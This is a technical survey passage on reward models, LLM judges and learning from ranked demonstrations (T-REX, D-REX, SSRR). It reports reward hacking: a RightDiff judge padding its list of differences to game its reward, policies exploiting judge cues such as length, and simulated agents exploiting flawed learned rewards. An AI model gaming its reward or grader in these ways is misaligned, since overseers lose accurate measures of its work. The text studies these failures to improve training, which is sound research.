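Reward models copy human labelers in the same way that object recognition systems do, but they learn which answers people call better instead of which photos people call cats. On this reading, learning from approval is indirect imitation, because the policy learns from a model that imitates someone's judgments. The reward model fits this description well, since it minimizes the loss used in behavioral cloning, agrees with raters about as often as they agree with each other, and can pick up their habits.

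Leike and colleagues argue that copying judgments is different in kind from copying actions. A demonstrator has to know how to do a task nearly perfectly, while a rater only has to recognize a good result. The reward model learns what to achieve, and RL is used to learn how to achieve it. Their example is Move 37 by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended but which turned the game in AlphaGo's favor.

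Move 37 supports Leike and colleagues' argument only if raters judge outcomes, because a reward model that had copied experts' opinions of single moves would presumably have scored it low. The backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot is a better example. People can recognize a backflip in a short clip, but they would have struggled to demonstrate one by controlling the robot's joints, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach it. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating is easier than producing, but they name an exception. To judge a bare yes-or-no answer, a rater has to know the answer already, although judging an explanation is usually easier than writing one.

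InstructGPT allows a rough comparison between copying demonstrations and copying judgments, because contractors from the same team supplied both. Raters preferred the model trained on judgments to the one trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. Raters who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the result doesn't just reflect the original group's taste. But the model trained on judgments had first been trained on demonstrations, and it learned from more prompts with about 12 times as much computation, so the type of data may not account for the whole difference.

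The three answers separate the two readings more cleanly. Suppose the demonstrator and the rater are the same person, who writes B only 30% of the time but usually prefers it when shown both A and B. A perfect copy of this person's actions also writes B 30% of the time. A policy that maximizes a perfect copy of the person's judgments always writes B, and anyone who compared enough of its answers with the person's could tell them apart. "Imitation one level up" is therefore accurate for the reward model but misleading for the policy, which doesn't have to resemble anyone. (How a learned judge can help when it contains only what raters already knew is a separate question.)

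An agent trained with a reward model can find good answers that no rater would produce, but it can also fail in ways that no rater would. Leike and colleagues contrast AlphaGo's Move 37 with agents that exploit a bug in a simulator. A high score for an unfamiliar answer can mean that raters would like it or that the reward model imitates them badly. The raters' recorded choices aren't enough to determine which, but raters can find out by judging the new answers themselves.

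## Language models as judges

The reward models described so far turn an answer into a single number. A language model can also evaluate answers in words. It receives a prompt and two answers, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict, such as "A is better". Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. When they train the judge and use its verdicts as rewards, they often call it a generative reward model.

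Because such a judge compares both answers directly, its verdicts don't have to follow from one score per answer. It could reproduce the cyclic preferences that a single score can't express, but it can also pick a different answer when their order is reversed.

### Three ways to make a judge

The simplest way to use a language model as a judge is to prompt it. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, were among the first to ask a language model to compare answers. The model continues the text of the prompt, and its training text contains reviews, graded essays and arguments about whose answer is better, so it imitates evaluative writing in general. Its only information about what the raters on a particular task prefer comes from the prompt.

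Supervised training on written critiques makes the judge imitate whoever wrote them, often another model. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet justify the choices recorded in a preference dataset, then trained their judge to reproduce about 8,700 of these justifications. Because the choices were already known, the justifications demonstrate how to defend a verdict but not necessarily how to reach one.

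Reinforcement learning rewards the judge's verdict without prescribing its reasoning. RM-R1 adds this as a second stage, with a reward of +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 otherwise. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses rewards of 1 and 0 instead. *JudgeLRM* (2025) trains judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone.

RL uses evaluation here to pursue imitation. Let x stand for the prompt and both answers, z for the judge's reasoning and l for the verdict in the label. With a reward of 1 for agreement, the expected reward is

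sum over z of π(z, l | x) = π(l | x),

which is the probability that the judge gives the labeled verdict. Behavioral cloning of the verdict would maximize the logarithm of the same quantity. For any one comparison, the two gradients point in the same direction. As in adversarial imitation, RL avoids the sum over chains of reasoning by sampling a few.

Cloning and RL produce different judges when people disagree. Suppose 73% of raters prefer B to A, and the judge picks B with probability q. It then agrees with a random rater with probability 0.73q + 0.27(1 − q). Cloning settles at q = 0.73, which gives 61% agreement. RL pushes q toward 1, where agreement is 73%. A judge trained by RL therefore imitates the majority's choice and loses information about how divided the raters were, although a KL penalty like the one in RM-R1 slows this.

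### One training step

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains an example that can serve for a typical training step:

1. The judge receives the question "What are the main causes of the French Revolution?" and two answers. Answer A lists economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of the American war. Answer B mostly blames the weakness of Louis XVI. People preferred A.
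2. The judge writes its reasoning. RM-R1's prompt asks for a weighted list of criteria on a question like this one. On math and code, it asks the judge to solve the problem before comparing the answers.
3. The judge ends with a verdict in a fixed format, and a program gives it a reward of 1 for A or 0 for B.
4. The judge repeats steps 2 and 3, for example eight times. If six verdicts are A, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO then assigns +0.58 to the six judgments that chose A and −1.73 to the other two.
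5. Training makes every token of the six judgments more likely and every token of the other two less likely.

Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same numbers in step 4 because GRPO rescales them. If all eight verdicts are the same, the judge learns nothing from the comparison.

With this training, a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best model that outputs only a score, which had 70 billion parameters. Its biggest lead was on the math part of RM-Bench, where it scored 91.8%, up from a previous best of 73%. On RewardBench, the score-only model was ahead by four points. Written reasoning seems to help most when the judge can work out the right answer.

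### How often judges agree with people

Studies from 2026 measured agreement on different tasks. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues) used pairs of chatbot answers from HelpSteer3. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues) used pairs of web applications that people had tried out and voted on. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues) tested whether judges can pick the answer that suits a particular user. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues) required a judge to decide whether short factual answers were correct.

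| Study | Sample | Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | About 2,000 pairs of chatbot answers | Qwen3-8B, prompted | 65.2% |
| Chi and colleagues | 6,858 pairs of web applications | Gemini 3 Flash, reading the code | 65.6% |
| Chi and colleagues | The same pairs | Gemini 3 Flash, with a recording of the application in use | 69.1% |
| Ma and colleagues | 2,830 pairs of answers for particular users | Gemini 3 Flash | 75% |
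| Yang and colleagues | 200 short factual answers | Qwen2.5-72B | 92% |

The 92% comes from the easiest task. The dataset supplies the correct answer, so the judge only has to recognize it in other words. In all 16 disagreements, people accepted the answer and the judge rejected it. On open-ended pairs, where guessing gives 50%, the judges agreed with people 65–75% of the time. Perfect agreement isn't a realistic standard there, since two InstructGPT raters agreed with each other only 73–77% of the time.

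The figure for particular users doesn't measure agreement with recorded human choices, because Gemini 3 Flash itself wrote both answers, one to meet a list of what the user wanted and one to ignore it. People then checked the answers. The judge did not see the user's history. It may have beaten chance partly because the answers that ignored the user's wishes were also slightly less helpful in general. People rated their helpfulness at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 or more for the answers that followed those wishes.

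For web applications, the recording gave the judge some of the evidence that voters had. A judge that reads only the code can miss a frozen screen or an animation that doesn't match the player's movement. But the recording helped some judges more than others, and GPT-5.6 Luna did about equally well with and without it.

Position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears, explains part of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues showed the HelpSteer3 pairs in both orders to two prompted judges. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same answer both times in 61.2% of pairs and Qwen3-8B in 67.9%, while coin flips would do so in 50%. The judges chose the human-preferred answer in both orders in only 45.2% and 53.6% of pairs. These figures imply that when a judge chose the same answer both times, it matched the human preference 74% of the time for Llama and 79% for Qwen, clearly better than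 the judges' overall accuracy. Asking in both orders is therefore an easy way to find the more reliable verdicts.

Whitehouse and colleagues tried to remove the position bias through training. One version of J1 earns a reward only if it picks the better answer in both orders. Another scores each answer separately from 0 to 10 and earns a reward if the better answer gets the higher score. Position can't affect this version, but it returns to one score per answer.

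### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

In the French Revolution example, the judge chose A for its better structure and wrote that both answers were factually correct. The human critic had preferred A because B contained historical inaccuracies. The judge still received the full reward, and training made its mistaken claim about B more likely.

This can happen because the formula for the expected reward adds up all reasoning that ends in the labeled verdict, counting sound and unsound reasoning equally. Wang and colleagues point out that this matters less in math, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right number. A judge that chooses between two answers, however, is right half the time by guessing.

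They measured the problem on HelpSteer3, which includes critiques written by people. They counted a judge's critique as flawed if Gemini 2.5 Pro found too little overlap with the human critique. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. Some of these critiques may have been sound, because a judge can have a good reason that the human critic didn't mention. All three judges date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

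Training a judge on verdicts alone seems to make its reasons worse. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured reasons before and after such training. The last column of the table shows their methods, STEP-GRM and RightDiff, which also reward the reasons.

| Measured on HelpSteer3 | Before RL | RL on verdicts alone | RL with rewards for reasons |
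|---|---|---|---|
| STEP-GRM: right verdict | 72.8% | 74.9% | 76.7% |
| STEP-GRM: right judgment on a single criterion | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |
| RightDiff: right verdict | 74.5% | 75.1% | 77.7% |
| RightDiff: right verdict without matching evidence | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

In both experiments, RL on verdicts made the verdicts slightly better and the reasons given for them clearly worse. The judge apparently learned to pick a winner from cues such as length and to make its criteria fit that choice. But the two papers share a lead author and most of their training data, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

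Bad reasons matter even when the verdict is right, because a policy trained on the verdicts can exploit the cue the judge relied on. GAD's student, for example, exploited length when the researchers froze its discriminator. RM-Bench tests for such cues by varying the style of the answers. RL on verdicts alone lowered the 8-billion-parameter RightDiff judge's accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%, but raised the 4-billion-parameter STEP-GRM judge's from 72.1% to 73.2%, so worse reasons don't always lower accuracy on this test.

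### Rewarding the reasons

The most direct remedy is to train judges to imitate human reasons as well as verdicts. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and a bonus if the main arguments also match a human critique. Judges trained this way overtook judges trained on verdicts alone after about 70 steps and stayed ahead. Because human critiques are expensive, a second model learns from a small set of them to predict the bonus for the rest of the data. This model keeps learning while the judge trains, since the judge's critiques change. The researchers report that this worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data.

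In October 2026, Sun and colleagues introduced decision certificates, which need no human critique. Their method, DeCert, checks whether a judgment's reasons alone support its verdict. It scores the judgment for soundness (whether its claims follow from the answers), coverage (whether it addresses the important differences, which another model lists without seeing the verdict) and decision support.

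DeCert calculates decision support for an answer as if the other answer were better on every criterion the judgment leaves open. For general questions, it gives correctness and instruction following a weight of 0.30 each, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. If the reasons establish only that A is clearer, B might be better on everything else, so the support for A is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70. If they also establish that A is more correct and more complete, support rises to 0.70 − 0.30 = +0.40, and A wins even if B follows instructions better.

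DeCert samples several judgments of each pair of responses and trains the judge to prefer the better ones, using SFT and then DPO. It always ranks a right verdict above a wrong one. If all the verdicts are right, it ranks the judgments by the quality of their reasons, so the judge can learn from pairs that would provide no training signal if only the verdict were rewarded. On HelpSteer3, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 73.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.2% to 71.5% for Qwen3-8B. Part of this gain comes from ordinary training on the labels. Sun and colleagues also compared DeCert with verdict-only training on the same data, and on RM-Bench DeCert scored 3.7 points higher for Llama and 2.7 points higher for Qwen.

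Sun and colleagues also tested whether the judge's reasons depend on the evidence, by editing one answer to change an important fact about it and checking whether the judge's reasoning changed accordingly. With DeCert, it did in 88.9% of cases for Llama, up from 64.5%, and in 93.4% for Qwen, up from 87.2%. Position bias also fell, although the training didn't target it. Qwen chose the same answer in both orders for 81.4% of pairs, up from 67.9%. These results are better evidence than a count of flaws, but Sun and colleagues caution that they don't prove the stated reasons produce the verdict.

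STEP-GRM, from November 2026, supervises each step of the evaluation. The judge lists criteria, decides which answer is better on each one, and then gives an overall verdict. A separate model assesses one criterion at a time without seeing the overall verdict, and the judge earns a reward for agreeing with it. A judge that awards every criterion to the answer it prefers overall loses reward wherever the separate model disagrees. Training also steers the judge toward criteria from a reference list that is available only during training. The separate model contributes most to accuracy on single criteria, which falls from 65.8% to 56.5% without it.

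RightDiff, from the same month, has the judge list the differences between two answers before it chooses any criteria. The judge must separate differences that matter, such as a factual error, from those that usually don't, such as length. Another model scores the list against reference evidence. The verdict's reward is multiplied by this score, so good reasons get no reward if the verdict is wrong. When Chen, Huang and colleagues added the score to the verdict's reward instead, right verdicts without matching evidence rose from 4.6% to 9.8%. They also had to limit how many differences count. Without the limit, the judge gamed the reward by listing 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, to match more of the reference evidence.

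### AI feedback and self-judging

Models supplied evaluations for training other models before anyone trained judges by RL. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) replaced human comparisons of harmlessness with a model's. People wrote a list of principles, and a model used them to criticize and revise its own answers, then learned from the revisions. Next, a model chose the better answer in each pair by the same principles, and a preference model learned from these choices. Human comparisons still supplied the signal for helpfulness.

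*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) used one model as both policy and judge. The model wrote several answers to a prompt, scored them, learned by DPO to prefer its best answer to its worst, and repeated the process. Such a model can improve if it recognizes good answers more reliably than it writes them, but it can't correct mistakes that it also misses when judging.

Current methods such as RM-R1, STEP-GRM and RightDiff make the principles more specific by generating criteria for each question or pair of answers instead of applying one fixed list. Models still judge their own work in coding, where they can get new information by running their programs. In Chi and colleagues' tests, an agent that tried out its applications repaired 75.5% of the broken features within five attempts, compared with 55.4% for one that relied on the code.

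### What anchors a chain of judges

When one model judges another, human evaluation can enter as principles, labels, critiques or known correct answers. J1 trains a judge on pairs of better and worse answers without using any human comparisons. For chat prompts, it gets the worse answer by having a model respond to an altered version of the request. For math, the worse answer is one with the wrong result. Training on these pairs made the 70-billion-parameter judge better at finding errors, raising its accuracy on questions of correctness from 65.7% to 72.9%, but its accuracy on real users' preferences rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The 8-billion-parameter judge gained about four points on both.

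In RightDiff, people choose between two answers, and a large Qwen model writes evidence about the same pair without seeing their choice. If the model's verdict matches the human label, the evidence is kept, and a smaller Qwen judge learns to reproduce it. RightDiff calls this evidence human-verified, but the label verifies only the verdict. Suppose sound reasons lead the large model to the right verdict on 60% of pairs, and it guesses on the rest. Half the guesses pass the filter, so a quarter of the remaining evidence is unsound. The filter has the same weakness as the verdict-only reward that RightDiff is meant to replace.

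Models also did much of the grading. For both STEP-GRM and RightDiff, a Qwen model prepared the reference reasons for the HelpSteer3 test. A judge that learned to argue like one Qwen model may score too high when its reasons are compared with another's. The verdict accuracies in the table avoid this problem because they are based on human labels, and they show smaller gains.

A small test by Wang and colleagues suggests that human critiques help language models judge other critiques. They labeled 49 critiques as right or wrong and asked models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 36 correctly by itself and 45 when it could compare the main arguments with a human critique. GPT-5 mini improved from 24 to 42. The models were much better at recognizing when a critique agreed with a human's reasons than at judging for themselves whether its reasons were good.

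Adding a model to the chain can reduce random errors, because a second judge that learns the first judge's most likely verdict can average them out. But if the first judge consistently prefers long answers, the second will learn the same preference, and comparing the two judges won't reveal it. Only evidence from outside the chain can, such as new human judgments of the trained policy's current answers.

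Yang and colleagues ran such a check after using their judge's verdicts to train models on factual questions. The judge's agreement with people rose from 89% before training to 95% after, whereas it should have fallen if the policy had learned to exploit the judge. With about 100 answers at each stage, the rise could be chance, but a large drop would have been visible. A drop is harder to detect for open-ended answers. If a judge normally agrees with people 75% of the time, a drop of about 12 points could go unnoticed in samples of this size.

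## Learning from ranked imperfect demonstrations

Raters usually compare behavior that the learner produced, but they can also compare demonstrations. If someone ranks imperfect demonstrations from worst to best, a learner can estimate a reward function that scores the better ones higher and then try to surpass them all. Cloning and ordinary IRL don't normally surpass the demonstrations, because cloning tries to reproduce them and IRL assumes they are nearly optimal.

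### Features with a known sign

An early method for outperforming the demonstrator used knowledge about features instead of a ranking. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, start from Abbeel and Ng's feature averages and assume the designer also knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. The designer reverses the bad features, so that "collisions" becomes "no collisions", and the unknown reward weights w then can't be negative.

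The learner plays a game against an imagined opponent who chooses the weights:

max over π, min over w of w · ( μ(π) − μ(demonstrator) ),

where μ is the list of feature averages and the weights sum to one. The result, v*, is the learner's gain over the demonstrator under the least favorable weights. It is never negative, because copying the demonstrator gives zero. Syed and Schapire prove that their algorithm earns at least v* more than the demonstrator, minus a small error. This guarantees an actual improvement only if some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature at once.

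Suppose the designer of the three-answer task knows that A and B are good and C is bad. The demonstrator gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The best policy in the game drops C and splits its probability equally between A and B, giving them 0.65 and 0.35. The rater's average score rises from 1.2 to 1.35, but the learner still favors A because the signs don't show that B is better. If the designer is unsure of all the signs and includes each feature together with its reverse, v* is zero and the learner copies the demonstrator.

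In a driving simulator, one demonstrator drove fast and hit other cars 1.1 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this behavior, while Syed and Schapire's drove equally fast but had only 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Syed and Schapire's method learned from this demonstrator to drive at medium speed without doing either. It got the same result with no demonstrations, so the known signs seem to account for the whole improvement.

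### How T-REX turns a ranking into a reward

People can often tell which demonstration is better even if they can't list the right features. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such judgments in an algorithm called trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX):

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. The recordings need to show only the situations, not the demonstrator's actions.
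2. The algorithm repeatedly picks two demonstrations and cuts a random clip of the same length from each. It labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one.
3. A neural network learns a reward for each state. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the clips labeled better toward higher total rewards.
4. RL trains a policy to maximize the learned reward.

Steps 3 and 4 are the same as in RLHF. Step 2 turns a few demonstrations into thousands of examples, whereas comparing 12 whole demonstrations would give only 66 pairs. Some of the labels are wrong, because a good demonstration can contain a bad stretch.

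Suppose three walkers cover 2, 4 and 6 meters in the same time, and a rater ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward of one point per meter fits the ranking. It also gives 10 points for covering 10 meters, which nobody demonstrated, and RL can then look for a way to do it. A clone that copied all three walkers equally often would average 4 meters.

Suppose the walkers also swung their arms through 10, 20 and 30 degrees. A reward of 0.2 points per degree gives the same totals of 2, 4 and 6, so it fits the ranking equally well. A reward that gives half the credit to distance and half to arm swing fits equally well too. Under this mixed reward, covering 10 meters with a 30-degree swing earns 8 points, but standing still with a 90-degree swing earns 9.

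Adding more walkers whose arm swing rises with distance wouldn't help. A walker who covers 5 meters without any arm swing would be more useful. If the rater ranks this walker above the one who covered 4 meters, the ranking contradicts both the arm-swing reward and the mixed one.

### T-REX on simulated robots

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. They trained an agent with RL, saved it at regular intervals and recorded one run from each saved version. They gave T-REX only the worst runs, ranked by their true reward. The table shows the distance covered.

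| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by time | RL on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 8.4 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 26.3 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
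| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings, but this means less when the demonstrations are poor. On Ant, where the demonstrations were the 12 worst runs, T-REX went three times as far as the best of them but less than 3% as far as RL on the true reward. GAIL, which had no ranking, also beat the best Hopper demonstration every time. Its bias toward long episodes might explain this, because a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls.

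For the "ranked by time" column, Brown and colleagues ignored the true rewards and ranked the runs by when the agent had produced them, assuming that a learner improves with practice. T-REX again beat the best demonstration in seven of eight settings, so the order in which a learner produces its runs can sometimes replace an explicit ranking.

### Atari games and human rankings

For each of eight Atari games, T-REX learned from 12 recordings of partially trained agents, with the score and number of lives hidden. Brown and colleagues also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the recordings in pairs. They collected six votes per pair, used the majority choice, and dropped pairs without a clear result. The table gives average scores for the best of three training runs, so it overstates typical performance.

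| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Accuracy of human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

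T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the human ranking. The human ranking's accuracy doesn't predict success well: T-REX succeeded on Beam Rider with a ranking that was 63% accurate and failed on Pong with one that was 80% accurate. In a separate test on Hopper, T-REX tolerated a ranking with up to about 15% of the pairs misordered. Brown and colleagues created these errors by swapping neighboring runs in the ranking, and confusing two similar runs probably does less harm than confusing a good one with a bad one.

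The clearest sign of extrapolation comes from Space Invaders, where the screen with the highest predicted reward showed all the aliens destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved. Q*bert is weaker evidence despite the policy's very high scores, because the learned reward correlated poorly with the true one and the policy scored by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that no demonstration used.

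The way clips are paired for comparison adds information that the ranking doesn't contain. In every game except Enduro, the clip from the better demonstration never started earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. This favors rewards that rise as a game goes on, which suits games where the player makes steady progress. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games without a clear winner.

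T-REX also learned from games played by human novices, given the true ranking of those games. It beat the best human score in three of five cases. It did not do so in Ms. Pac-Man or in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0 against a human best of 2,600. Both games, like Hero, require the player to find a way through a maze while pursuing several goals.

### When extrapolation works

Brown and two of his coauthors later studied when a learned reward is good enough to surpass the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove that this is guaranteed if

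demonstrator's shortfall > feature gap + 2ε / (1 − γ).

The shortfall is the difference between the reward of the best possible policy and that of the demonstrator. The feature gap is the largest difference between the feature averages of the best policy and those of the learned policy. The largest error of the learned reward in any state is ε. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the last term is 2, compared with a total discounted reward of at most 100 if each step earns no more than 1. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is poor, because the shortfall is larger. It also requires the learned reward to be accurate in every state, including states that no demonstration reached.

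Rankings help because each comparison rules out some rewards. The first rules out the all-zero reward, which fits any unranked demonstrations. Under idealized assumptions, each random comparison halves the set of candidate rewards, so ten comparisons leave about one candidate in a thousand. But comparisons of similar demonstrations are not random. In the walking example, all three pairs rule out the same rewards because distance and arm swing always rise in the same proportion.

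### D-REX: a ranking made with noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum also wanted to do without the human ranking. Their algorithm, disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), makes its own:

1. Train a clone on unranked demonstrations.
2. Run the clone with different amounts of noise. At a noise level of 25%, for example, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
3. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more noise.
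4. Train a reward and a policy on this ranking with T-REX.

The method replaces the human's judgment with the assumptions that the demonstrator does better than chance and that adding noise to the clone makes its behavior steadily worse. A simple model supports the second assumption. If there are so many possible actions that a random one is almost always wrong, a clone that picks a right action 70% of the time makes about 30 mistakes in 100 steps without noise, 65 with 50% noise and 100 with full noise.

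D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, using one demonstration for each of two robots and ten for each of seven Atari games. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 59 and D-REX scored 95. The exception was Pong, where D-REX lost by 9.5 points on average, although the best demonstration had won by 14. GAIL did better than D-REX on Hopper. In every game except Pong, D-REX also beat an agent whose only reward was a point for each step it survived, so D-REX's reward contained more than a bonus for staying alive.

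D-REX can fail even when its assumptions hold, as the example with three answers shows. The demonstrator earns 1.2 from the rater and random answers earn 1.0, so noise does make the answers worse. Suppose D-REX ranks a perfect clone's answers above random ones. The rewards it fits are then the same, up to a constant, as AIRL's log-odds for a learner that answers at random. With a single choice, maximizing these rewards amounts to sharpening, so the learner always answers A and earns only 1.0.

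Longer tasks give D-REX more room to improve on the demonstrator. A Breakout player who tries to clear bricks but often misses will clear even fewer when noise is added. Because D-REX bases its reward on the state of the screen, RL can find better ways to clear bricks than the player used. But noise also disrupts pointless habits. If a walker always swings its arms, both distance and arm swing shrink as the noise increases, so D-REX can mistake arm swing for progress even if no human ranking linked the two.

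### Using the amount of noise

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) proves that with three runs, D-REX's loss places the middle run's total reward exactly halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% would therefore give the same rewards as 0%, 50% and 100%. The proof assumes that each run's total can be set independently. A network that scores states has less freedom, since a run with 1% noise visits nearly the same states as one with none, but the loss still pulls the totals toward equal spacing.

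Chen and colleagues' method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates how quickly performance falls as noise is added to a policy. It first uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to learn a policy and a reward from the demonstrations. It then runs the policy with different amounts of noise and scores each run with the AIRL reward. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve to these scores and trains a new reward whose total for each run matches the curve at that noise level. To make the initial scores more reliable, they also add noise while AIRL is training, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL.

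| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

The reasons for SSRR's lead vary by robot. On Hopper, most of the gain came from better data. The correlation between D-REX's reward and the true reward was −0.02 with runs from a clone and 0.88 with runs from Noisy-AIRL, while SSRR reached 0.94. On Ant, the curve mattered much more, since D-REX reached only 0.20 with the Noisy-AIRL runs and SSRR reached 0.97. For the policies in the table, Chen and colleagues used whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, which requires knowing the true reward.

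A real robot arm also learned a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. Its successful returns were 32% faster than those in the demonstrations and dropped more sharply. The arm succeeded in 75% of its attempts, compared with 20% when trained with AIRL.

### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

The arm-swing problem also occurs in experiments with far more data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between runs of three simulated robot tasks. They generated the runs by adding different amounts of noise to expert policies, as in D-REX, but used the true reward to label the better run in each comparison. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true reward.

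| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed was weakly correlated with reward in the training data, and the spinning robot moved its joints far faster than anything in that data. The learned reward function gave the spinning policy 45.0 points and the policy that actually reached the target only 3.4, so the failure came from the learned reward, which RL had optimized successfully.

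The feeding robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front, so the model had learned to reward reducing the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, which can go below zero, instead of the distance between them. Removing irrelevant features helped the reaching robot but couldn't fix this error, because the spoon's position is relevant.

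Reward learning also failed when the reward model's input didn't include the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell to 4%. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the view contained enough information to feed someone but too little for the reward model to learn what the comparisons were based on.

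Accuracy on new pairs can't reveal these errors if they come from the same source as the training pairs. In some tests by Tien and colleagues, reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%. Penalizing the policy for leaving the training data didn't help either, because the policy could also exploit the discriminator that estimated the penalty. Raters could catch such errors by comparing the trained policy's runs, as in RLHF on simulated robots, but T-REX and D-REX omit this step.

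*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem reward confusion and relates it to a known failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so agents could learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

### Demonstrators of mixed skill

Large collections of demonstrations are often unranked and come from many people with different levels of skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) proposes a method that infers these levels from the data, without using a human ranking or assuming, as D-REX does, that more noise always means worse behavior. It also criticizes T-REX and D-REX for fixing the reward before RL begins, because RL can take the agent to states absent from the demonstrations.

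Inferring skill without a ranking still requires an assumption about what skilled behavior looks like. If most walkers shuffle and a few stride, the recordings alone aren't enough to determine whether the shufflers are clumsy or the task is to walk quietly.

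## Optimizing a score by supervised learning

T-REX and D-REX learn a reward from ranked demonstrations and then use RL to maximize it. If every attempt has a score, a learner can also improve through supervised learning. It can clone the attempts that scored well, or it can learn which actions tend to precede which scores and then take the ones that tend to precede high scores. Both approaches use the cloning loss, and the scores determine what the learner copies.

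### Cloning the best attempts

Peters and Schaal (2007) introduced reward-weighted regression for robot control in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. The learner acts, and supervised learning then fits it to its own actions, each counting in proportion to its reward. With a perfect fit, one round gives

new π(y) = π(y) · r(y) / E[r].

We can halve the rater's scores for the three answers so that they lie between 0 and 1, giving 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The learner starts as a copy of the demonstrator.

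| Weighted copies | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.83 |
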